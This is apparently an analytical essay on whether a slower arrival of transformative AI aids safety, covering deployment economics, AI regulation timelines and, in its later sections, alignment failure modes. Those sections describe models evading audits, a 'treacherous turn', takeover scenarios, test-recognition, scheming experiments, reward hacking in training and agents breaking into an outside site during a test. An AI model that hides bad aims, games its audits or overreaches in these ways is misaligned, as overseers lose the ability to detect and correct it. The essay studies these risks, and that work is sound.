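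In his commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) called for more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, rather than for releasing everything at once. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar sequence. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system immediately or must test it in a sandbox, a restricted trial, and then uses the trial results to decide between public release and withdrawal. Staged access fits this pattern, and a late arrival would leave time for longer trials.

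The case for early adoption also depends on how the evidence arrives. If laboratory research would reveal the harm in time without public use, as Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume in an earlier model, regulators learn nothing from early adoption. Extra years would then favor waiting wherever adoption is irreversible. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* in Economic Policy, Gans thinks laboratories are unlikely to be enough for harms such as misinformation, disruption to education and job losses. That is plausible for those harms, because they depend on how millions of people respond, but much less plausible for scheming by a model against its developer, which researchers have already studied in the laboratory.

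Two of Gans's simplifications matter for transformative AI. His regulator faces the same technology in both periods, so what it learns early still holds later, but in iterative deployment the later system is more capable than the one people tested. He also wrote mainly about harms from which society could recover, such as automation, misinformation and cyberattacks. A trial that could itself end in catastrophe is irreversible, even if the developer could easily have switched the system off beforehand.

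### How deployment can shorten the wait

The calculations above assume a fixed arrival date, but deployment may bring it closer, because customers pay developers, who use the money to train more capable systems. In the extended version of Gans's model, an earlier arrival would reduce W. If early adoption cut W from 10 to 4, the highest acceptable probability of harm with reversible adoption would fall from 0.79 to 0.63. Early adoption would still be worthwhile in many cases, but in fewer than if the arrival date were fixed.

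Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed its finances before its stock-market listing in late 2026. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives its revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in those six months. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, $2.38 billion of this went to serving customers and an estimated $5.93 billion or more to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

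Tom's Hardware also estimates that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. That comes to nearly $11 billion, well above the $5.93 billion. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million in the half-year, but sales now cover most of what it spends on building the next models.

OpenAI depends much more on investors. Its revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its operating loss grew to $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Deployment helps such a company indirectly, because investors are more willing to cover losses when they see sales growing. But that growth can stall, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) shows. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end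 of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections.

Developers have also made financial commitments that would be hard to meet if they slowed down. Estimates of Anthropic's commitments for future computing range from more than $500 billion, in Daily Sabah, to roughly $800 billion, in Tom's Hardware. Many of these agreements require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. About 80 percent of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. A company in that position would find it expensive to wait 13 months between releases, even if it thought the wait would make its systems safer.

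How much sooner this money brings transformative AI depends on what is delaying it. If developers lack computing power, revenue will help them buy more. If they need a new idea, revenue may help much less, although it also pays for researchers to look for one.

Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that pauses to finish a repair may lose customers to one that does not. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models, lower prices and AI agents. Over the same quarter, Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140 percent to about 47 percent.

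*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms. When firms compete for the whole market, each devotes less to investigation than a monopolist would. Their total investigation can still be higher, because several firms are looking and any one of them may find the harm. This is more likely when luck largely decides who wins, since a firm then gives up little by investigating. When the better-funded product reliably wins, competition reduces total investigation and leaves more of it to regulators.

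Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that rivals would deploy anyway. A company that held back alone would lose revenue and lessons, and transformative AI would arrive at about the same time. This is a good reply for a small company in a crowded market.

This reply is weaker for a market leader. Anthropic says in its filing that demand exceeds its computing capacity. If its rivals face similar shortages, they could not have served all its customers immediately had it withdrawn, and some of the money would not have reached any developer for a while. The reply also explains only why each company deploys. If all of them give it, they may together shorten the period they all say they need.

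### What models learn from their users

Repeated releases can also change the models in ways that developers did not choose. People publish the AI output they like, developers collect it along with other text from the web, and the next model learns from that text. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied this loop in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. They use "iterative deployment" to mean the training effect, whereas OpenAI uses it to mean a safety strategy.

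The researchers imitated the loop with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, and three kinds of planning puzzle: stacking blocks, directing rovers on Mars and pushing boxes around a grid. They gave the model 1,000 puzzles of each kind. A program checked the answers and discarded the wrong ones. The researchers trained the next generation on the correct answers from the current and earlier generations, and repeated the process. When they had several correct solutions to a puzzle, they kept the shortest.

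After five generations, the model solved 196 percent more of the block and box puzzles and 401 percent more of the rover puzzles. It also found longer solutions. In the block puzzles, the original model's plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35. Most of the improvement came in the first three generations.

Corrêa and colleagues proved that this process is a special case of reinforcement learning. In a standard method called REINFORCE, each answer changes the model in proportion to the answer's score. If good answers score 1 and bad answers score 0, the bad ones have no effect, and the model changes in the same direction as if engineers had trained it only on the good ones. People who decide which answers to publish therefore act as scorers, even if neither they nor the developer intended it. The researchers call this an implicit reward.

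In the experiment, the reward was correctness, which a program could check. Users may prefer flattery, confident mistakes or help with something a developer meant the model to refuse. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such preferences could work against safety training and build up over generations. They did not test this, and their small model solving puzzles is very different from a commercial system. But the GPT-4o update shows that the worry is reasonable. OpenAI had deliberately added users' ratings to the training score and still did not foresee the effect. It would have less control over preferences that reached the model through text from the web.

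Developers can counteract these preferences by filtering their training data and adding further training, but they first have to notice the change. That could be harder when each model differs only slightly from the last. If a fault became 1 percent more common with every release, it would be twice as common after 72 releases, yet a developer that compared each model only with its predecessor would probably miss it. Developers would therefore need to compare each new model with much older ones as well.

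## How long institutions need to adapt

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within five days. Governments, schools and hospitals change far more slowly, and the case for iterative deployment depends on their adapting too. Deployment is supposed to prompt them to adapt. People use a product, it harms some of them, and somebody records the harm. Voters or officials then demand a response, legislators write a rule, and an agency finds the staff and money to enforce it. If the rule works badly, legislators revise it.

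### From a product to an enforced rule

Illinois completed the legislative part of this process quickly. Senator Mary Edly-Allen presented Senate Bill 315 to a committee on 13 May 2026, the House passed it unanimously two weeks later, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and pay for an annual independent audit.

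Supporters of the Illinois law could point to recorded harm. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) quotes the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, on what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and on the use of AI to attack a municipal water utility. Edly-Allen did not want to repeat lawmakers' minimal approach to social media, according to Schweikert's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026). Illinois could also copy much of its text from laws that California and New York had passed in late 2025.

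Putting the law into practice will take longer than passing it. Most of its duties, including the audits, start in January 2028, a year later than first proposed. TechNet, an industry group, complained that auditors would have to make subjective judgments because no national standards existed. Didech replied that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the work. If he is too optimistic, Illinois will not have enough competent auditors to carry out the required audits.

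The European Union has moved much more slowly with a much broader law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The Act entered into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots) began in August 2025, and enforcement of those duties began in August 2026 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). The Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining these powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

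The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The EU has postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the official reasons: technical standards came late, and countries were slow to set up their authorities. Those authorities were due by August 2025. Germany had its enforcement framework in place by November 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). Other countries were still setting theirs up in October, according to a data-privacy lawyer at a conference covered in Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026).

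The EU can act faster on a narrow problem. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the set of amendments that postponed the high-risk rules, also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, and the ban took effect in December 2026. At that point the Commission was still collecting comments on how the ban should apply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

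These cases give a rough idea of how many rounds of rule-making would fit into 4 years and into 18:

| Rule | Start | End | Years | Complete rounds in 4 years | Complete rounds in 18 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes | Omnibus proposed, November 2025 | Ban applies, December 2026 | Just over 1 | 3 | 17 |
| Illinois audits | Committee, May 2026 | Audit duty applies, January 2028 | 1.6 | 2 | 11 |
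| EU enforcement over general-purpose models | Act proposed, April 2021 | Powers begin, August 2026 | 5.3 | 0 | 3 |
| EU rules for most high-risk systems | Act proposed, April 2021 | Duties apply, December 2027 | 6.6 | 0 | 2 |
| EU rules for high-risk AI in products | Act proposed, April 2021 | Duties apply, August 2028 | 7.3 | 0 | 2 |

The table leaves out the time harm takes to appear before anyone proposes a rule, and the time needed to find out whether the rule works. Allowing a year for each would lengthen the round for general-purpose models to 7.3 years, so only two rounds would fit into 18 years. Gary Marcus, a skeptic of short timelines, may have been thinking of such delays when he wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot".

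But rounds can overlap, and some problems do not need a new law. Britain's financial regulator has said it will not write AI-specific rules. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) explains that banks and insurers must instead apply the existing rules on keeping important services running when something fails. On the day the EU's deepfake ban took effect, the Commission used an older law, the Digital Services Act, to question Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps.

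A slower rise in capability would also make each round more useful. In the earlier worked example, AI systems gain 60 points on Epoch AI's index before transformative AI arrives. If that takes four years, a law that legislators and regulators need 5.3 years to prepare comes into force after transformative AI arrives. If it takes 18 years, AI systems gain about 18 points while the law is being prepared. The law would still be out of date when enforcement began, but much less so.

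### Slow adoption and fast attackers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions will have decades to adapt, almost regardless of what happens in the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products well. A laboratory can make a sudden advance, but the speed of the other two stages depends on how quickly people and organizations change.

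The main historical example of slow adaptation is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. To gain much from them, factory owners had to redesign whole buildings around production lines and change how they trained and managed workers. AI may be following a similar path. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

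If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, institutions would have time to adapt even if very capable systems appeared in 2028, so a late arrival would help less than it seems to. Their argument is most convincing for harms that grow with use, such as job losses or bad decisions by hospital software. When adoption is slow, a hospital can stop using a faulty tool before most others have bought it.

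This argument is less convincing for deliberate attacks, because a criminal group doesn't need to wait for the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that existing defenses, such as controls on dangerous biological materials, also work against attackers who use AI. They add that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favor defenders. But someone at each water company and hospital still has to fix the flaws, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say such organizations change slowly, so attackers may adopt AI first.

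Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm when something goes wrong. Most of their recommendations, including early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government and incentives for defenders to use AI, would help however AI develops. They admit that some of their other proposals, such as promoting open model releases, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

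### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that governments cannot keep dangerous capabilities scarce forever. The first model with a given capability may be very expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a powerful home computer only a couple of years later. She calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

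A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access, for example by encouraging developers to keep the strongest models private for a time, or by improving forecasting so that preparation starts before the capability exists. For cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and building the best models into defensive software. For biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She calls these only sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

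The length of these buffers depends on how quickly other developers can copy a capability, so a late arrival does not automatically lengthen them. If progress at the frontier slows while copying keeps getting cheaper, the followers will catch up. The clearer benefit of a late arrival is that fewer buffers would overlap. Suppose ten dangerous capabilities appear at regular intervals on the way to transformative AI, each with a two-year buffer. If they all appear within four years, defenders have to prepare for about five at a time, compared with about one if they appear over 18 years. Toner worries most that several threats will arrive together within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil.

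Two years is long enough for a narrow ban, and perhaps for a law like the one in Illinois, but not for another AI Act. Most of the work would have to come from agencies that already have legal powers and money. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way of deciding what those agencies should do. They leave aside the question of which AI systems exist and who has them, and look for points at which society can still prevent damage:

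- **Avoidance** makes harmful use harder or more costly. A company might hide its employees' contact details from criminals who want to send them fraudulent emails.
- **Defense** stops the harmful use from succeeding, for example by training employees to recognize the emails.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after an attack succeeds. If attackers use stolen access to shut down part of the power grid, engineers who have practiced restarting it can restore service sooner.

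Society would have to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, and checking whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives everyone more time to do this. They also warn that an institution can know what to do and still fail to do it. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

So far there is little evidence that this kind of preparation works for AI. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call existing resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) adds that the broad frameworks for adaptation don't specify how to carry them out, while companies' safety policies assume that prevention will succeed. Extra years would give governments time to test their plans, but the tests would need funding.

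### Whether time alone helps

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Ben Landau-Taylor criticizes campaigners who want to slow AI down so that the world has time to "get its act together". He thinks that institutions gain and lose competence over time, and that American government has been declining for decades. A delay of arbitrary length could therefore move the arrival of AGI into a worse period as easily as a better one. He sees no good reason to expect AGI soon, but if he did, he would want it to come even sooner, before the decline went further.

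He supports the claim of decline mainly by ranking presidential administrations, and says he won't argue it at length because it is no longer controversial. Even if he is right about government in general, officials can get better at one task while the state as a whole gets worse. The AI Office had never questioned a developer under its new powers before August 2026, and by November it had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic with detailed questions about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

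Landau-Taylor also complains that advocates of delay cannot name a mechanism that would turn time into better decisions. Iterative deployment supplies one. A reader who replied to his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum expected dangerous AI to cause many smaller accidents before a catastrophe, and thought slower development would leave time to learn from them. Financial regulators learned in a similar way from the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, and introduced new limits such as automatic pauses in trading.

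This reply means that institutions learn directly from events and only indirectly from the passing of years. Ten years with several visible accidents might change the law more than 18 years without any. Governments do sometimes prepare in advance. For example, the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H funded work on protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had become widespread. But that took a clear forecast and officials willing to spend money based on it, and a late arrival guarantees neither. Landau-Taylor's advice to build competent institutions now, because nobody knows when they will be needed, is good whether the wait is long or short.

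### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that faces anyone trying to control a new technology. Early on, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it has become expensive. People now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

Extra years give regulators more time to learn about AI's effects, but also give people more time to become dependent on it. Whether regulators gain overall depends on whether knowledge or dependence grows faster, which will differ between uses of AI. Regulators could learn within a few years that a hiring tool discriminates, while employers could still go back to reading applications themselves. The effects of AI tutors on children might take 15 years to become clear, and by then schools might have reorganized around the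 tutors. In Gans's model of irreversible adoption, an early mistake does more harm when a long period of use follows it.

The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules shows both effects. It gives standards bodies another 16 months to work out what the rules should require, or 12 months for AI inside regulated products. But the rules will generally cover a system that was on the market before the new start date only if its developer significantly changes the design after that date. A credit-scoring system that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain exempt for years. The exemption also gives developers a reason to keep old designs, even where a new one would be safer. Systems for public authorities come under a separate provision.

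### Rules that can change

Laws can also become entrenched, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry that regulation will lock in today's categories. If a law treats all AI in insurance as high-risk, for instance, software that reads scanned forms falls under the same rules as software that refuses claims. If a law distinguishes only between fully automated decisions and all others, it discourages people from inventing better forms of human oversight.

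Illinois's AI law has a similar problem with its numerical thresholds. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Only a handful of companies meet these thresholds today. But if the cost of matching a capability keeps falling, as Toner expects, a small company in the 2040s might train a dangerous model with too little computing power to be covered. Legislators in 2026 could not have known what threshold would suit 2045, so it will need to be updated.

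*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, because regulators begin with little information and the technology keeps changing. Regulators would review each rule at set intervals and update it as they learned more. The paper treats extreme risks separately and suggests working through disaster scenarios in advance, since regulators might not get to learn from the first disaster.

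Legislators already use parts of this approach. The AI Act introduced its duties in stages, and from 2027 the Commission begins a period of review that could lead to amendments, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*. Under the EU's deepfake ban, a developer whose system could foreseeably produce the banned images must have adequate safeguards. The law's introductory text ties "adequate" to the state of the art, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Developers will therefore have to use better filters as they appear, without a new law. The Illinois law makes developers review their safety frameworks every year.

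The first revision of the AI Act is a mixed precedent. The EU fast-tracked it in about eight months so that the new dates would take effect before the old deadline in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A large, slow system can therefore change its rules quickly when it has to. But the EU postponed the high-risk duties before they took effect, so regulators learned little about whether the duties were right. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* also records an exemption for machinery that followed lobbying by the German chancellor. If transformative AI arrives late, regular reviews would give regulators more chances to correct mistakes and industries more chances to weaken rules they dislike.

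### Systems that stay inside companies

Most of this process starts with people using a product. If a developer keeps its strongest systems for its own staff, teachers cannot learn how the systems affect homework, or employers which jobs to redesign. Some adaptation is still possible if the developer tells outsiders what it has built. Didech supported the Illinois law by citing Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had said was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. Anthropic's warning influenced legislators who had never used the model.

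Regulators can get some of this information by law. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest reporting large training runs and sharing the results of tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment. With such reports, Toner's buffer could start before the developer released a system, and a water company could prepare for a new kind of attack.

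People outside AI companies also bear some of the risk from the companies' internal systems. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies have changed. The Commission relies heavily on their answers. According to Uuk, an open letter from three civil-society groups pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check them. Until regulators can do that, the public will mostly learn about internal systems from what companies choose to disclose and from accidents too large to hide.

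## When lessons from earlier systems stop applying

Extra feedback cycles make transformative AI safer only if lessons from weaker systems still hold for stronger ones. Suppose that 95 percent of what developers know still holds after a step of 3.75 points on Epoch AI's index, the average step in the four-year example. If lessons fail at a constant rate per point, 98.9 percent would still hold after a step of 0.83 points, the average over 18 years of quarterly releases. Smaller steps therefore make the newest lessons more reliable, but on either schedule only about 44 percent of what developers learned from the first system would still hold 60 points later.

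But lessons may not stop applying at a steady rate. If many of them stop applying at the same level of capability, for example when models become able to fool their monitors, some step will cross that level whether there are 16 steps or 72. Critics of iterative deployment mostly worry about this kind of failure.

### Repairs that hide a problem

In most engineering, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth (2022) argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that humanity would probably survive advanced AI if this loop kept working, so he looks for ways it could break.

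He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They could fix bugs, but it is easier to stop the software from reporting them. The dashboard then improves while customers see the same failures. Over time customers probably see worse ones, because nobody inside the company can tell what needs fixing.

Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the scores come from people's judgments, has the same flaw. RLHF fixes some real faults, but if people overlook a fault, they reward the answers that contain it. This can happen even if the model is neither clever nor deceitful. Wentworth expects a company building AGI to notice some problems in advance, train until it no longer sees them, and end up with problems that are harder to see.

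One objection is that organizations hide problems from themselves all the time, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that it was hard to wipe out humanity with 20th-century technology, however badly an organization handled its errors. That answer works for extreme risks, but the objection still has force for lesser ones, since a hidden fault in a chatbot may eventually do enough visible harm for its developer to find it.

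Wentworth also describes faults that nobody has hidden. In one example, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works and shares the plans without thinking to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. Leaded gasoline also worked as intended, and its damage became clear only after decades of large-scale use. Eighteen years of use might reveal slow damage like lead's, but the generator's danger would go unnoticed in ordinary use until somebody built the bomb.

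*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, defends trial and error for early AGI. The title comes from the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The company audits a model several times during training, using many methods at once, to look for misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It keeps monitoring the model after deployment. If the researchers find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training, change the method and try again. They stop when the model appears safe, or change plans if it keeps failing in the same way.

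Anthropic did something similar on a small scale with Claude 3.7. Partly trained versions exploited flaws in how programming tasks were scored, and Anthropic adjusted the training, which reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it.

The author accepts that each round puts some selection pressure on the audits. If a company has only two or three methods, a few rounds could select a model that evades them. The author thinks a company with excellent versions of all the proposed methods might go through thousands of rounds without much loss.

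The kind of repair matters more than the number of rounds. Suppose half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, and the audits catch 90 percent of those and never reject a good one. A developer that keeps trying until a model passes has about a 9 percent chance of ending up with a misaligned model, however many attempts it takes, as long as each attempt is independent of the others. But if the repairs teach models to pass the audits, the audits will catch fewer misaligned models. If they catch only half, the chance rises to 33 percent.

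Using several methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Six independent methods that each catch half of misaligned models would together miss about 1.6 percent of them. If all six relied on what a model writes about itself, a model that described itself misleadingly could pass them all.

The case for bumpers depends partly on short timelines. "Putting Up Bumpers" says that a proper understanding of alignment could take many years and that developers probably won't wait for it. If transformative AI arrives in the 2040s, developers may have those years, and they might learn more by finding out why a training method works than from further trial and error.

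*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) replies directly to Wentworth. It describes a hypothetical, extremely careful project that starts with a roughly human-level AI, already trained to accept correction and shutdown, and tries to make it fully reliable. The author puts the chance of ruin at 25 percent from a jump in capability, 50 percent from deception and 70 percent from confusion about what to aim for. If these risks are independent, the project has about an 11 percent chance of success. The author offers this figure as thinking aloud and agrees with Wentworth that the project would probably fail, but the two disagree about whether anyone can know this in advance.

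In the discussion, Wentworth objected that training can reward a model for writing as if it had searched its own mind for bad intentions, but cannot select for the search itself. The author compared this to teaching algebra. A student might pass one test by cheating or memorizing tricks, but harder questions and closer supervision make it less likely that a student who passes did so that way. Wentworth answered that when people measure an easy substitute for what they care about, they usually find that they measured something else.

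Tests are better at revealing missing abilities than bad aims. A student who cannot solve equations will eventually fail a hard enough algebra test, but a capable model with bad aims may have good reasons to pass a test of its aims.

### Behavior that depends on power

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how years of good results could mislead careful people. Its scenario begins with AI systems that drive vehicles and control military robots. Sometimes a truck crashes or a drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgment, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from real data that smarter AI is safer. By this time the critics have a history of false alarms, and large industries depend on the technology. Researchers then test a more general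 AI in a sealed environment. It behaves better and better as they make it smarter, so they let it out, with disastrous results.

In what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, an AI with bad aims cooperates while it is weak, because people would stop it otherwise. Once it is strong enough to win, the same aims lead it to stop cooperating.

An AI can become dangerous without having plotted from the start. Bostrom imagines one whose final aim is to make its sponsor happy. For years it does this by giving helpful answers and earning money. Then it becomes capable enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more effective. An audit before that point wouldn't find a secret plan because the AI doesn't have one yet.

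In another version, an AI deliberately malfunctions in a way that engineers find interesting or reassuring. They shut it down, draw a false lesson from the malfunction, and place more trust in the next system, which has similar aims.

If a well-meaning AI and a patient hostile one behave identically while they are weak, observers cannot use good behavior during that time to tell them apart, even if they watch for 18 years instead of four.

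Bostrom's argument is one reason people worry about a first critical try, the first time AI systems could disempower humanity if they attempted it. If they succeed, nobody can learn from the failure. Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that this alone need not be alarming. A sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because the water might contain deadly poison, but it almost certainly does not.

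Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time. The moon landing succeeded because engineers had learned enough in safer settings that resembled the real one. People can also learn about AI from research and from failures short of catastrophe, including takeover attempts that they catch. He thinks the real worry is that no safe setting will be similar enough to the dangerous one. That claim needs a separate argument. One such argument is the treacherous turn, since researchers cannot safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over.

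Misaligned models may also make many failed takeover attempts before any decisive one. For a takeover to come without warning, every earlier misaligned model would have to judge its chances correctly and wait. If each release had an independent 5 percent chance of making a premature attempt that people caught, the chance of at least one warning would be 56 percent over 16 releases and 98 percent over 72.

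If each model's patience is independent of the last one's, a late arrival helps a great deal. That independence is doubtful because successive models share much of their training, so if one is patient, the next may be too. Developers would also have to recognize a clumsy attempt for what it was. If they only trained the next model not to repeat it, that model could wait longer instead.

Carlsmith distinguishes several ways AI could take over. One system might be able to do it alone, or several might by coordinating. Many systems might also disempower humanity without coordinating, if they all seized power within a short period or over a longer one. Time helps most when the attempts are spread out. If one AI escapes control in one country and another does so elsewhere six months later, people have six months to deal with the first.

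He thinks people should try to keep power distributed and improve defenses so that no single AI is ever able to take over. A late arrival leaves more time for this. But people will probably need powerful AI to defend against other powerful AI, in cybersecurity and in armies. Two decades of adoption could therefore make a takeover harder for any single system but easier for many systems acting together.

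### Evidence about concealment

Since 2025, researchers have measured some of the abilities and behaviors that concealment would require, including evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested. In a study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recognized at least 98.9 percent of conventional tests but identified only about 5 percent of simulated conversations as tests.

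Suppose a model misbehaves in one situation out of ten, but only when it does not think it is being tested. At those rates of recognition, 100 conventional tests would have about a 10 percent chance of catching the misbehavior even once, while 100 simulated conversations would almost certainly catch it. Making tests more realistic can therefore be far more useful than running additional conventional tests.

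However, GPT-5.2 was answering a direct question, so its answers show that it can recognize tests, but not that it thinks about them unprompted or behaves differently because of them. A simulation of ordinary conversations also contains no opportunity to take over, so it could not reveal a model that was waiting for one.

Models sometimes behave differently in tests than in real use, but the difference doesn't always suggest deceit. The six models respected warnings less often in a test than in real use, whereas a model trying to look safe would have respected them more often in the test. A developer relying on that test would still have drawn the wrong lesson about real use.

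OpenAI's scheming experiments with Apollo Research are closer to Bostrom's worry. The models that schemed less after training may have become more honest in general, or they may have become better at recognizing that they were being tested. The lower rate is welcome either way, but only greater honesty would be likely to carry over to a model with more power.

Monitors can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act. OpenAI's long-running model clearly described in its reasoning how it was getting past an automatic check, so one safeguard can reveal what a model hides from another. But a single case that monitors could read doesn't show how often models misbehave without writing down their intention. Researchers can count those cases only if they have another way of finding them.

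One way to get that count is to plant a known problem. *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that researchers who know all the company's audits should build a misaligned model and try to get it past those audits. In an earlier trial, under fairly favorable conditions, Anthropic researchers found important facts about a model's alignment that ordinary behavioral tests did not readily show. Their methods included prompting the model to speak as someone other than its usual assistant character and examining patterns in its internal activity.

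If auditors miss a model that was deliberately misaligned to test them, their audits need improvement. Catching it shows only that they can catch that model, and a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

The essay also reports essentially no natural cases of misalignment that clearly would have escaped thorough testing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody can count the cases that every test missed. The essay also mentions a problem raised by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model changes its behavior when it sees something that testers cannot fake. His example is RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it. A model could behave well until it saw the factors, which would tell it that it was not in a test made before anyone knew them. A real opportunity to seize power might be similarly hard to fake.

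These experiments show that models have some of the abilities they would need to keep a hostile aim secret across a long deployment, though none shows a model doing so. They also show that good test results cannot rule out such secrecy.

### A different kind of system

Lessons could also fail because transformative AI works differently from the systems people have studied. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) thinks large language models will never reach AGI as he defines it, and that somebody will eventually discover a learning method closer to that of the human brain. He guessed that AGI was "probably 5–25 years" away, a range that extends well into the 2040s.

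Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. A fairly small genome specifies it, and the same basic design has allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets without being redesigned for each. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. These models get most of their power by imitating human text, which gives them useful abilities quickly but makes it unclear how they could go far beyond human knowledge.

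He expects the new method to attract little attention until it can do something language models cannot. After that, he thinks reaching superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario. He expects the transition to take two years at most, and possibly no time at all if a single training run goes all the way to superintelligence.

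On this view, developers probably would not deploy the new kind of system before it became superintelligent, even inside their own companies. Training would be so cheap that they would feel little pressure to earn money from customers, and an engineer could achieve more by improving the model than by preparing it for release. Test results would also go out of date quickly, because the system would keep learning and might later work out something it had failed to understand during a test. Society could spend 20 years learning from language models and still have almost no experience with the system that became superintelligent.

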